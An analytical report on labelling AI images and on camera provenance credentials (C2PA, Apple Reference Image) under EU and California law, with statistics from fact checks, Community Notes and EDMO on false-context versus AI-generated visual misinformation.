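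Deployers, who use an AI system in the course of their work, must tell the public when they publish a deepfake. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them. A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

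The code of practice sets out specific methods for providers to meet their general duty, including combining a watermark with signed metadata. The European Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026 and followed it with guidelines on 20 July. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with Article 50 either way. OpenAI announced its support a day after the code was published and asked that it stay "grounded in methods that work in practice".

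California's AI Transparency Act requires the makers of AI generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure must give the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The makers must also provide a free detection tool and let users add a visible label. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The Act was due to take effect at the start of 2026, but an October 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed it to August 2026 and added duties for other companies.

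| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU: Article 50 takes effect, and generators that launch from this date must mark their output |
| 2 August 2026 | California: makers of large generators must add disclosures and offer a detector |
| 2 December 2026 | EU: the marking duty extends to generators already on the market before August |
| 1 January 2027 | California: large platforms must let users see provenance data and must not knowingly strip it |
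| 1 January 2028 | California: makers of new cameras and phones must offer an option to record provenance |

The EU's December deadline, which Wu and colleagues list as the end of a transition period, has just passed. It matters more than the August date for most existing pictures, because people were already using the most popular generators by August. China's rules on visible and hidden labels for AI content took effect earlier, in September 2025.

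The picture of the French couple shows how these duties fit together. The rule for providers is meant to produce watermarks like OpenAI's. If the deployer rule covered the account that first posted the picture, the account's AI notice was the kind of disclosure it requires. But on a plain reading, the people who later shared the picture without the notice weren't deployers, since they hadn't used an AI system to make it. The law therefore requires a visible notice on the first copy and relies on the hidden watermark to identify the rest. California's platform duty should help from January, if platforms display what they find in a way that people notice.

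Neither law would have required any notice on the Hezbollah photograph, because no AI system made or altered it.

Labelling content as AI-generated also doesn't excuse a false claim. Wu and colleagues describe a fabricated video of a bridge collapsing in Chongqing, which its publisher had labelled as AI-generated. The Chinese authorities detained the publisher anyway. Viewers might have thought the label meant that AI had reconstructed a real accident.

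### Generators that add no marks

The obvious objection is that people who set out to deceive will use a tool that doesn't mark its output. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* notes that many image tools have little incentive to adopt provenance standards. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download. Wu and colleagues' examples include the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1, which can generate and edit pictures on a user's own computer. The laws can require developers to build in marking, but they have much less control over what people do with a copy of the model.

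People can also remove the marks. EBU Spotlight, the European Broadcasting Union's verification service, warns that tools claiming to remove SynthID are in circulation, and Wu and colleagues cite research published in August 2026 that removed watermarks from AI images. Marks are therefore weakest against a determined and skilled opponent, such as a state running a disinformation campaign. This makes OpenAI's argument about detecting such campaigns less convincing than its argument about helping ordinary people check everyday pictures.

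Supporters can reply that most people use whatever image generator is popular and convenient, rather than looking for one without a watermark. The account that posted the picture of the elderly couple used ChatGPT and disclosed that the picture was AI-generated, and the harm came from people who copied it. A mark that the generator's maker adds by default works well in such a case because it doesn't require anyone involved to plan ahead or cooperate.

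It is hard to judge from published fact checks how many AI fakes fit that description, because a watermark gives a fact checker a quick and definite answer, making a marked picture easier to write about than an unmarked one that merely looks suspicious. The October cases show that marks can establish where a picture came from, but a fair estimate of their coverage would have to start with a sample of AI fakes that researchers had identified without using the marks.

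## The case for recording provenance in the camera

Marks on AI images can't expose a false caption on a real photograph, so supporters of capture credentials want the camera to sign a record of when and where it took a picture. Anyone who later finds the picture with a different date or place can check that claim against the record. C2PA's members, the main camera makers, and news agencies such as AFP all back some version of this idea.

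Some people supported recording provenance in the camera long before AI images became convincing. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, writes that the human rights group WITNESS and its partners began building their own capture tools about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as fake. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture*, an account of prototypes with Canon, Reuters and others, notes that photographs often circulate for years after someone takes them. By then the original caption may be lost, and a record inside the file could replace it.

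### What the camera signs

A capture credential has the same kind of manifest and signature as the credentials on a generated image, but the camera supplies the statements. According to *Content provenance and authentication for trusted content with C2PA*, a European Broadcasting Union report (Hoffmann, Arcidiacono et al., 2025), these may include the camera model, date and time, location, and the photographer's copyright and contact details. At the time, camera makers had not disclosed exactly which of these they record.

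Editing software then adds to the record. A Lightroom example in slides by Bray (2025) lists changes to exposure and sharpness, and a rotated crop. A publisher can add a caption and sign that too. In one of Hoffmann and colleagues' examples, a photograph of people voting comes with a signed statement from Canada's public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, that it shows the general election in Mexico City on 2 June 2024. The broadcaster signed it on 15 July, six weeks after the election.

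The capture date usually comes from the camera's clock, which may be wrong. The signing date can come from a timestamp authority, an independent service that confirms a signature existed at a particular moment. SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* cites the software company Camera Bits as saying that most cameras that sign photographs leave out timestamps. Bray's slides list the timestamp on Google's Pixel 10 phone as "untrusted". The system Canon began offering to news organisations in May does include trusted timestamps (Canon, 2026).

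A timestamp added after a photograph was taken can still show that the photograph is older than the event it supposedly depicts. If an independent service confirms that a picture existed in July 2024, the picture can't show a flood in 2026, whatever the camera's clock said. Proving that a picture is recent is harder, because it requires evidence that the picture did not exist before a certain moment.

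Apple's Reference Image, a feature of the iPhone 18 Pro, records both limits. Gregory describes the process:

1. The user switches to Reference mode, in which the sensor leaves the picture completely unprocessed.
2. The sensor signs the raw data, together with the earliest time at which it could have captured them.
3. The phone's security chip signs details such as zoom and exposure, and the phone soon adds a latest possible time.
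4. If the user chooses, Apple's servers check that the sensor and phone belong together, do the minimum processing needed to make the picture viewable, and sign the result.

The system doesn't use location, so it can help detect a false date but not a false place. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that it is also separate from C2PA.

### A flood photograph from 2024, reposted in 2026

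Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a flooded high street on 12 June 2024. The camera signs it with the date and location. The photographer crops it, and the agency adds a caption, a trusted timestamp and its own signature. On 3 November 2026, after heavy rain in another country, somebody posts the picture with the words "Our town this morning".

If the credentials are still in the file, the platform can verify them and read the date. It then has to work out what the post claims. "This morning" means 3 November 2026, which conflicts with a record from June 2024. Vaguer captions will be harder for software to interpret, but a platform could avoid the problem by displaying "Taken in June 2024" beside the picture and leaving the comparison to viewers. That would give viewers a useful warning without anyone having to trace the photograph.

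Few viewers would currently see a camera's provenance record. IPTC explains that most people need a browser plugin to notice credentials, although LinkedIn puts a small "cr" pin on images that have them. Signed files are also very rare. The software developer Tim Bray had trouble finding a signed photograph online for *C2PA Investigations* (2025), because social media and professional publishing software routinely remove metadata. A mid-2026 crawl reported in IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images, or about one in 450.

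So the picture will more probably reach the viewer without its credentials, as a flood photograph with no date. Even LinkedIn removes the data from the copy it displays, according to IPTC, so a picture saved from there and posted elsewhere no longer carries the record.

C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record in an online database and make it findable from the picture alone. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-founded group that promotes the standard, calls this *durable Content Credentials*. One method is to add a watermark containing an identification number that a checker can look up. This kind of watermark doesn't mean that AI made the picture. Hoffmann and colleagues put its capacity at 40 to 100 bits, which is enough for an identification number but far too little for a caption. The other method uses a *fingerprint*, a short code that describes how a picture looks. Software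 calculates the code from a copy of the picture and searches the database for similar ones. The agency has to add a watermark before publishing the picture, but a fingerprint doesn't require any change to it.

If the agency had used either method, a fact checker could upload the stripped copy and recover the record from June 2024. The platform could do the same automatically for every upload, which is probably the best argument for durable credentials. Reverse image search might also find the agency's original, but someone has to run the search and interpret the results.

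The last version of the flood picture is a screenshot with "PRAY FOR OUR TOWN" in large white letters across the bottom. The screenshot is a new file with no credentials, so recovering them depends on whether the watermark or fingerprint survives the changes to the image. IPTC lists cropping, colour changes, rotation and screenshots among the changes that both can survive, but it doesn't list added text.

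For example, a simplified fingerprint might divide the photograph into 64 squares and record whether each is lighter or darker than average. If the screenshot changes 3 squares and the lettering changes another 10, for a total of 13, a database search that allows 10 differences will miss the original. A search that allows 15 will find it, but will also return more wrong matches. If unrelated pictures matched on each square only by chance, a search of 100 million pictures would return about one wrong match with a limit of 10 and about 1,200 with a limit of 15. Real photographs have a lot in common, such as a bright sky at the top, so the true numbers would be higher.

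This is one reason to have a person look at the results. Someone who sees the agency's original beside the screenshot can easily tell that they are the same picture. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) recommend fingerprints only for manual investigation and have more confidence in a watermark that leads to a securely signed manifest.

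AFP has tried this kind of recovery with its own photographs. In a trial with Nikon and the watermarking company IMATAG, AFP's cameras signed each picture and the agency stored the signed original. It then added a watermark to the edited version before distributing it. A fact checker who found a copy could upload it to a verification plugin, which read the watermark and fetched the original for comparison. Hoffmann and colleagues report that AFP used the system successfully during the latest US elections, but they give no detection rate. The trial was designed to recognise AFP's photographs rather than to catch false captions, although a dated original would help with both.

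### Which false captions a record can contradict

A recorded date and place help against only some kinds of false context. The table uses the five subtypes that Dufour and colleagues distinguish, and it applies when the record is intact and accurate.

| What the caption gets wrong | The camera's record | A caption signed by the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Date or time | Contradicts it | Contradicts it if the caption gives a date |
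| Location | Contradicts it if the camera recorded the place | Contradicts it if the caption names the place |
| Identity | No direct help | Contradicts it if the caption names the person or object |
| Circumstance | No direct help | Contradicts it if the caption describes the event properly |
| Missing context or wrong creator | May show which device or program made the file | May name the creator or supply the context |

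A post that gives the wrong name or event for a photograph often gives the wrong date too, and the camera's record can still show that the post is wrong. A signed date would have done this for the 2023 photograph of Hezbollah's exercise.

The Westminster Bridge photograph is much harder, because the only false part was the woman's supposed indifference. A capture credential would have confirmed everything checkable in the post and might even have made it more persuasive. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) found that participants rated news images as more credible, and trusted the news source more, when provenance information appeared beside the images. This effect helps honest publishers, but it could also help a propagandist with a genuine photograph.

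A publisher's signed caption can cover identity and circumstance because a person wrote it, but for the same reason it can be wrong. In March 2024 the BBC published a video of people fleeing through a cemetery in Haiti's capital, with its fact checkers' findings in the signed credentials. They had matched gravestones and a large tree to existing images, and worked out from the shadows that the video was filmed in the morning. The BBC later learned that a social media user had added most of the gunfire on the soundtrack from an older video. It muted that part and added a correction, which Hoffmann and colleagues reproduce from the credentials. A signature can show that nobody has changed the BBC's findings since it signed them, but viewers must still decide whether to believe them based on how far they trust the BBC. Young and colleagues acknowledge this limit for all signed provenance.

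### False dates with valid signatures

Someone who wanted to pass off the 2024 flood picture as new could display it on a good screen and photograph it with a signing phone in November 2026. The new file would have a genuine signature and a correct capture date that supported the false caption. MacRumors' *Apple Details How Reference Image Proves a Photo is Real* (2026) reports that Apple presents its feature as a way to prove that something happened. Strictly, the feature proves only that light reached a sensor. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* does check that the subject was three-dimensional.

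C2PA records also have weaknesses. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), an independent security analysis, showed that an attacker could replace the trusted timestamp on a signed picture and that checkers would display the new date without a warning. An attacker could, for example, change the flood picture's timestamp from 2024 to 2026. Any capture date in the signed statements would stay the same, so a careful reader of the full record might notice the mismatch, but someone who saw only the summary might not.

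Location is even less secure on some phones. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores it in a part of the file that the signature doesn't protect, which C2PA allows so that people can remove it for privacy. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a Pixel photograph, and a checker displayed the false location. Apple leaves location out altogether, so a signed record currently protects better against false dates than against false places.

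Checks of provenance data can also give inconsistent results. After a photographer showed that a Nikon Z6 III could sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of Adobe's tools still reported the signature as valid, and another tool reported it as invalid. A picture from a pilot programme run by Arizona's secretary of state passed the checks in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The flood photograph would need to pass after more than two years.

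IPTC replies that recent versions of the standard have fixed early problems, for example by requiring secure timestamps. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but they found that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Their argument about timestamps is stronger than IPTC's, because requiring a timestamp doesn't help if an attacker can replace it. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence. The flaws are less serious for everyday recycled photographs, since most people who repost an old flood picture won't bother to forge a timestamp.

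### Photographers who must stay anonymous

The details that reveal a false caption can also identify the photographer. A person who films police violence could be in danger if the file records the exact time, the place and the device. IPTC therefore treats redaction as essential, but many tools don't yet support it well. In the meantime, IPTC recommends "clean slate stamping", in which a newsroom deletes all existing credentials when it publishes a picture and adds new ones that contain only what it will vouch for.

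Replacing the camera's record with the newsroom's own assurance protects the source, but viewers then have to rely on the newsroom. If the newsroom also leaves out the date and place, the picture loses the details that could contradict a false caption later. A less precise record might be a reasonable compromise, since "June 2024" would disprove a later claim that the picture was taken "this morning" just as well as a time to the nearest second.

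Every finished Reference Image carries the same Apple signature, so a viewer can confirm that an iPhone took the picture without learning whose iPhone it was. This suggests that Paul Reinitz, a consultant formerly at Getty Images, slightly overstates the conflict when he tells IPTC, "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." But the photographer has to send the picture through Apple's servers, and InfoQ reports that developers questioned an anonymity guarantee that depends on Apple's cloud. Google's approach also reveals little about the device, which the record identifies only as "Pixel camera". Unlike Apple's feature, signing on the Pixel 10 is not optional, according to Bray.

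Privacy is also a reason for platforms to keep stripping metadata. *C2PA Investigations* calls this "arguably a good default choice" on social media, where people may not realise that a holiday photograph contains their location. A platform could instead remove the location and leave the date and signature, but only if the standard and its checkers handle partial removal properly.

### Cameras, newsrooms and platforms in late 2026

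Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera with C2PA signing, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Support has since spread unevenly. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) criticised Samsung in particular because its Galaxy S25 phones added credentials only to photographs edited with AI. The feature therefore does not help when a photograph without AI edits is presented in a false context.

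Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the camera app on Google's Pixel 10 signs every picture, whereas Apple's feature is opt-in. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reported that Apple's feature would not be available in China at launch, and that EU users would be able to view reference images but not take them. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony has recently opened its system to individual photographers, who can buy a licence.

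| Maker | Support for capture credentials | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Leica and Nikon | Some high-end cameras | Older versions of C2PA |
| Canon | EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II | System for news organisations, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa |
| Sony | Several Alpha cameras, and some video models | Individual photographers can use it for stills only |
| Google | Every picture from the Pixel 10's camera app | Location unprotected on the Pixel 10 Pro |
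| Apple | Reference Image on the iPhone 18 Pro | Opt-in, separate from C2PA, no location |
| Samsung | None for ordinary photographs on the Galaxy S25 | Credentials only on pictures with AI edits |

The broadcaster France Télévisions signs its daily news programmes. IPTC reports that YouTube uses C2PA data to identify footage "created with a camera", while TikTok reads manifests on upload to label AI content. Both platforms' labels describe how a video was made, so neither would show a viewer that a flood video was two years old. The platforms could display a date from the same record, so the obstacle is partly their choice of what to show.

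### Photographs with no signature

Most photographs available for reuse have no capture credentials and never will. The pictures from Lahore in 2013 and Aaramta in May 2023 predate Leica's first signing camera. California will require camera makers to offer signing from 2028, but even if every new camera signed its pictures from then on, people could still reuse decades of unsigned ones.

News agencies can partly make up for this by signing their archives. Young and colleagues note that a publisher can add credentials to existing media, including its own statements about their origin. A signature from 2026 proves that a picture existed when the agency signed it, though it can't independently prove that the picture dates from 2013. If an agency had signed the Lahore photograph in January 2026, a secure timestamp would refute any later post that presented it as breaking news. This works only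 for pictures in the archive, and many recycled videos come from ordinary people's phones.

The remaining objection is that signing some photographs may make people distrust the rest. IPTC expects audiences to become more suspicious of content without credentials, and hopes that missing credentials will eventually be a warning sign. Treating them that way would cast doubt on more than 99% of images, based on figures from IPTC's own crawl. It would be especially unfair to witnesses with older or cheaper phones, and it would give officials an easy excuse to dismiss genuine footage, which is the problem WITNESS set out to solve.

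Young and colleagues share this concern and call for research into displays that don't discredit legitimate unsigned media. Until platforms keep the records, a missing signature is weak evidence even against a picture that supposedly comes from an agency that signs everything, because a genuine agency photograph saved from social media will usually be unsigned too.

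## How much visual misinformation uses real photographs in false context

The case for putting context first depends on how common false context is. Two very different collections, one of fact checks and one of notes by X users, provide good evidence that images in false context are the most common kind of misleading image. On X, they also account for more than half of misleading images, though probably only by a small margin among the images that attracted the most attention.

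### Fact checks up to November 2023

The historical evidence comes from AMMeBa, a dataset Dufour and colleagues built from 135,838 English-language fact checks on 166 websites. The oldest fact checks date from the mid-1990s, but most appeared after 2016. The 83 raters relied on what each fact check reported rather than judging the pictures themselves. About 80% of the claims depended on a picture, a video or a recording, and from 2022 video was more common than images.

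The raters sorted images by kind only when the fact check linked to a working copy of the original post, so the findings on false context rest on two smaller sets, of 32,320 and 14,282 claim-image pairs. Context manipulation was the largest class throughout, followed by images of plain text and then pictures with altered or synthetic content, so the kinds that take the least work were the most common.

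That is enough to support the weaker claim. On the stronger one, Dufour and colleagues write that "simple" methods, particularly context manipulations, still made up a majority when the data ended. This doesn't establish whether context manipulations alone made up more than half. Context manipulations also cover more than real photographs, including satire reposted as fact and a computer rendering of a temple in West Bengal that circulated as a view of the Ram Mandir, a different temple then under construction.

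AI-generated images were rare until spring 2023, but by November they were nearly as common as ordinary photo edits or pictures with altered words on a sign or other object. Part of the rise reflects what interested fact checkers. When a fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral in March 2023, many organisations wrote about it. The average number of fact checks per AI image rose sharply, then soon fell back to the level for other edited pictures. Dufour and colleagues removed duplicates before calculating each image type's share, so repeated coverage of the Pope picture did not inflate the figures. But fact checkers looking for AI fakes probably also covered some that they would otherwise have ignored.

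### False captions written on the picture

In most of the context manipulations, text laid over the image supplied the false context. This surprised Dufour and colleagues, who point out that such images are easy to share because nobody has to copy a separate caption.

When a caption is printed across the photograph, the file itself contains the claim and text-recognition software can read it, but the evidence against the claim is still outside the file. Some images imply a false claim without stating it, by combining several pictures with a few words.

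About 40% of the context manipulations fitted none of the subtypes, such as a wrong date, place or identity. The raters applied strict criteria, and Dufour and colleagues did not sort the remainder. We therefore cannot tell from these data what proportion of false captions would be contradicted by the date and place recorded in capture credentials.

### Community Notes up to January 2026

AMMeBa's data end before most of today's image generators appeared. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) provides a more recent count using its CONVEX dataset, which draws on Community Notes, where X users write notes on posts they consider misleading. X shows a note publicly once raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

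The supplement to *The Synthetic Media Shift* describes how the researchers built the dataset:

1. They took the 2,316,374 notes in X's release of 6 January 2026 and kept the 1,806,168 that described a post as misleading.
2. They searched these notes for words such as "photo" and "screenshot", which gave 112,629 notes, and for words such as "video" and "footage", which gave 133,682.
3. They downloaded the posts and dropped any that were deleted, suspended or otherwise unavailable. For the image set, they also dropped posts without an image.

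This left 66,135 image entries and 86,131 video entries, each consisting of one note and the post it concerns.

| Kind | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| False context ("miscaptioned") | 39,820 (60.2%) | 65,095 (75.6%) |
| Edited | 15,397 (23.3%) | 8,030 (9.3%) |
| AI-generated | 10,785 (16.3%) | 11,060 (12.8%) |
| Other | 133 (0.2%) | 1,946 (2.3%) |

On these figures, false context accounts for a clear majority of both images and videos, and it was the largest group month by month. The number of edited items stayed fairly stable, while AI-generated items increased steadily at first and then faster, especially among videos. Several jumps in AI-generated items coincided with the release of a popular generator or its addition to a free product, such as GPT-4o's image generation in April 2025.

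A post with two notes appears twice among the entries. False-context images had an average of 1.89 notes each, compared with 1.78 for AI-generated ones. Dividing by these averages, so that each post is counted approximately once, changes the shares only slightly, to about 59% false context, 23% edited and 17% AI-generated.

The keyword search matters more. A note containing the word "photoshopped" qualifies for the image set even if it doesn't otherwise mention a picture, and "deepfake" does the same for the video set. The dataset would miss a note that reads only "This happened in Turkey in 2019" or "This is AI", because neither contains a search word. The search therefore favors edited images, which suggests that their 23.3% may be somewhat high. The search words also include "graphic", "logo" and "thumbnail", so some of the miscaptioned images must be charts or screenshots rather than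 photographs.

### How the researchers labelled 152,000 entries

There were too many notes to read by hand, so Chrysidis and colleagues combined two automatic methods. One searched each note for phrases such as "old photo", "digitally altered" or "AI-generated". The other used Gemma 3, an AI model from Google, to choose a category based on the post, the note and any images. If the two methods disagreed, the researchers gave Gemma both answers, had it choose again, and used the majority of the three labels.

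In practice, the model determined nearly all the labels. None of the phrases appeared in 73.7% of the entries, so Gemma labeled those in a single reading. Where a phrase did supply a label, Gemma's first reading matched it 87.9% of the time. When they differed, Gemma's second reading matched its first in 81.1% of cases. This reliance on the model may not be a problem, because the list of phrases for false context includes "misleading", which could equally describe an edited picture.

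For posts that contained only a video, Gemma used the text alone, without access to the footage. Its classifications of those posts therefore reflect what the note's writer believed about the video.

The researchers also labelled 600 entries by hand, 100 for each combination of kind and medium. These labels matched the automatic ones for 92% of false-context images, 95% of edited images and 91% of AI-generated images. The figures for video were 91%, 88% and 87%. Errors of this size would not change the main result. Even if 8% of the false-context images belonged in other groups, and no images in those groups were false context, false context would still make up about 55% of images. Under the same pessimistic assumption, it would make up about 69% of videos.

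Checking a sample of 600 entries can show how well they were sorted, but not whether the notes were right. Most posts in the dataset never received a note that raters agreed on, so the only evidence that they were misleading may be one user's opinion.

### How quickly each kind gets a note

Notes on AI-generated content arrive later than notes on the other kinds, but raters are somewhat more likely to agree about them.

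| Kind | Median wait for the first note | Posts where raters agreed on a note | Notes needed for agreement | Agreed notes that were helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-context images | 9.4 hours | 28.4% | 1.47 | 66.8% |
| Edited images | 8.5 hours | 30.4% | 1.42 | 70.5% |
| AI-generated images | 11.7 hours | 30.5% | 1.41 | 69.4% |
| False-context videos | 9.1 hours | 29.5% | 1.41 | 71.1% |
| Edited videos | 9.8 hours | 29.9% | 1.40 | 71.2% |
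| AI-generated videos | 11.3 hours | 36.2% | 1.26 | 81.4% |

(The last column only makes sense as a share of the notes on which raters reached a verdict, because most posts had none.)

Chrysidis and colleagues write that AI-generated content reaches consensus more quickly once someone has flagged it. They measure speed by the number of notes needed rather than hours. The advantage is largely confined to video. AI-generated images do almost exactly as well as edited ones, and notes on edited images are slightly more likely to be rated helpful.

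Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that AI-generated content often has visible flaws and that note writers can cite outside tools, which gives raters something definite to agree on. A false caption on a real photograph may require more argument. A link to the original should be enough to show that an old photograph has the wrong date, but raters on opposite sides of a political dispute could easily disagree about what a crowd in a real photograph was doing.

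Raters agree less often about false context, so counting only the notes they agreed on would make it look less common. Multiplying each kind's share of posts by its rates of agreement and helpfulness gives a rough estimate of this effect. By this estimate, false context accounts for about 57% of the images with a helpful note, edited pictures for 25% and AI-generated ones for 18%. For videos, the figures are about 71%, 9% and 20%. False context is therefore still the majority when notes that raters rejected or ignored are left out.

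### What the most viral posts contain

A count of posts gives a picture with 12 likes the same weight as one with 120,000. Chrysidis and colleagues therefore looked separately at the top 1% of posts each month, ranked by total reposts, likes and replies. For each kind, they divided its share of these viral posts by its share of all posts. A ratio above 1 means that kind was more common among viral posts than among posts overall.

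The average ratio was 0.91 for false-context images, 1.02 for edited images and 1.56 for AI-generated ones. Multiplying each ratio by that type's overall share gives an estimate of its share of viral images. The products add up to 104, so they need to be scaled down to 100.

| Kind of image | Share of all entries | Average viral ratio | Product | Estimated share of viral images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
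| False context | 60.2% | 0.91 | 54.8 | 53% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 1.02 | 23.8 | 23% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 1.56 | 25.4 | 24% |

AI-generated images make up about one in six of all entries but about one in four of the viral ones. False context is still by far the largest group among the viral entries, but its share is only just over half. The ratios for video were closer to 1, at 0.97, 1.13 and 1.25, and the same calculation gives shares of about 73%, 11% and 16%.

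The estimate is approximate mainly because it combines an average of monthly ratios with a share for the whole period. Suppose, for example, that AI-generated images make up 5% of all images and 15% of viral ones in one month, and 30% of both in the next, with equal numbers of posts in each month. The monthly ratios of viral share to overall share are 3 and 1, which average 2. The overall share across both months is 17.5%, so this method would estimate the viral share at 35%, when it is actually 22.5%.

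Something similar may have happened here. The ratio for AI-generated content rose most sharply in mid-2024 and mid-2025, while the number of AI-generated posts grew fastest towards the end of the period. If so, 24% is too high for the whole period. It could still be too low for the last few months, when many more AI-generated posts could have gone viral.

The numbers behind each monthly ratio are also very small. One per cent of 66,135 entries over nearly three years is about 20 a month, and three or four of those would be AI-generated if AI-generated entries were represented in proportion. One extra viral AI-generated fake would raise a month's ratio by about 0.3.

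The viral total also favours AI-generated content because it counts a like the same as a repost, although a repost spreads the picture to new people and a like may only show amusement. After adjusting for how common each reaction is on X, Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated posts drew relatively more likes, while false-context posts drew relatively more reposts and replies. None of these counts measures how many people saw the post.

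The 53% estimate could easily be a few points too high or too low, and false context might not account for most misinformation among viral images. The claim that it is the most common type is much safer, since its estimated share is more than twice that of either of the other two types.

### AI content in European fact checks since October 2025

More recent figures come from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network whose members include more than 30 fact-checking organisations. Each month it surveys them and totals their articles on AI-generated content. EDMO (2025) reported a record share of 12% for October 2025. EDMO reported another record for November, and *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (EDMO, 2026) reported a share of 16% for December.

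| Month | Fact-check articles | Articles on AI content | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,722 | 210 | 12% |
| November 2025 | 1,486 | 205 | 14% |
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| January 2026 | 1,633 | 325 | 20% |
| February 2026 | 1,253 | 211 | 17% |
| March 2026 | 1,690 | 338 | 20% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

AI content's share of European fact checks peaked at 20% in January and March, fell to about 11% by May, and rose to 15% in June. EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) gives 15% again for September, after another dip in August. If the trend of the first four months had continued, the share would have reached a third by the summer. AI content is now an established part of what European fact checkers deal with, but it hasn't kept growing at last winter's pace.

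Much of the monthly variation follows the news. EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) reports that 39% of all March articles concerned that war, and that both sides' supporters used AI to exaggerate attacks. EDMO's *Disinformation uses the Olympics to spread anti-Ukrainian false news* (2026) links February's AI content to fake pictures of athletes and of politicians with Jeffrey Epstein. EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026) attributes June's increase to a craze for AI-generated and often sexualised clips of supposed football fans at the men's World Cup. An article about one of these clips counts the same in the total as an article about a fake missile strike.

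Better tools might also explain some of the rise, because a watermark makes an AI-generated picture quicker to confirm. Google opened its watermark check to users of the Gemini app in November 2025, during the steepest increase. But OpenAI began adding the same watermark to its images in May 2026, and the share for June was still well below its January peak. New generators also came out during the winter, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether the rise came from more fakes or easier detection.

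EDMO does not count false-context images, so its series can't directly show whether AI-generated content has overtaken them. The two seem closely mixed in its list of the four most widespread false stories in January. EDMO's *Crises in the USA, Venezuela, Greenland and Iran fuel disinformation in Europe* (2026) describes three of the four as "videos and images (AI or out of context)" about celebrations in Venezuela, protests in the United States and protests in Iran. For the Iranian protests, people used AI to generate fake demonstrators and also reused footage of unrest in Greece from two months earlier.

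In CONVEX, false context accounts for 72% of the image entries that aren't AI-generated, and edited pictures account for nearly all the rest. If that balance stays the same, false context would fall below half of all image entries once AI-generated images passed about 31%, and AI-generated images would become the largest group at about 42%. They made up 16% of image entries over the whole dataset, with a higher share by the end of the period it covers.

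### Why the percentages differ

EDMO's 15% and CONVEX's 16% are percentages of different things, so their similarity is not evidence that two independent methods agree.

| Source | What it counts | Coverage | False context | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dufour and colleagues | Pairings of a claim with an image | English-language fact checks to November 2023 | Largest class | Rare until spring 2023 |
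| Chrysidis and colleagues | Pairings of a note with an image post | X to January 2026 | 60.2% | 16.3% |
| EDMO | Fact-check articles on any subject | EU countries and Norway, September 2026 | Not counted | 15% |

EDMO's total includes articles about claims with no picture, such as false statistics and invented quotations. If about 80% of fact-checked claims involve media, as Dufour and colleagues found in their sample, then 15% of all articles corresponds to about 19% of those with media, and January's 20% corresponds to 25%. Both adjusted figures are below the 31% at which false context would no longer be the majority, although this comparison mixes European articles about every medium with image posts on X.

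EDMO also counts articles, whereas Dufour and colleagues count distinct images. If ten organisations debunk the same picture, whether it is AI-generated or a recycled photograph, EDMO adds ten to its total. Pictures that cross borders will therefore count for more than those that stay in one country.

The numbers also depend on definitions. EDMO's reports for October and November refer to stories that use AI-generated content, while those from January onwards refer to content "created or manipulated" with AI, which would also cover a real photograph altered with an AI tool. In March, real footage of Benjamin Netanyahu circulated with the claim that it was AI-generated, as supposed proof that he was dead. Under Dufour and colleagues' definition, this is a context manipulation because the claim misstates the nature of a genuine video, but a fact checker filling in a questionnaire might reasonably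 have entered it under AI.

The share of AI content also varies by country. In a London School of Economics election study of 402 items, AI content was a majority only in the US sample, so an accurate worldwide average can still mislead an American newsroom about what it is likely to face. AMMeBa uses English-language fact checks, which may likewise be a poor guide to visual misinformation in other languages.

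### What fact checkers and note writers choose

All of these totals include only pictures that somebody decided were worth checking. Fact checkers cannot cover everything, and they tend to pick claims that are spreading or could do harm. Dufour and colleagues presume that this selection is at least somewhat proportional to a claim's impact. If they are right, a count of fact checks is a crude measure of impact, which makes it more useful for setting priorities but less reliable for estimating how common each kind of visual misinformation is.

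The share of AI content also differs between organisations. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks, well above EDMO's share for any of these months. British users may encounter more of it, or Full Fact may be more interested in it.

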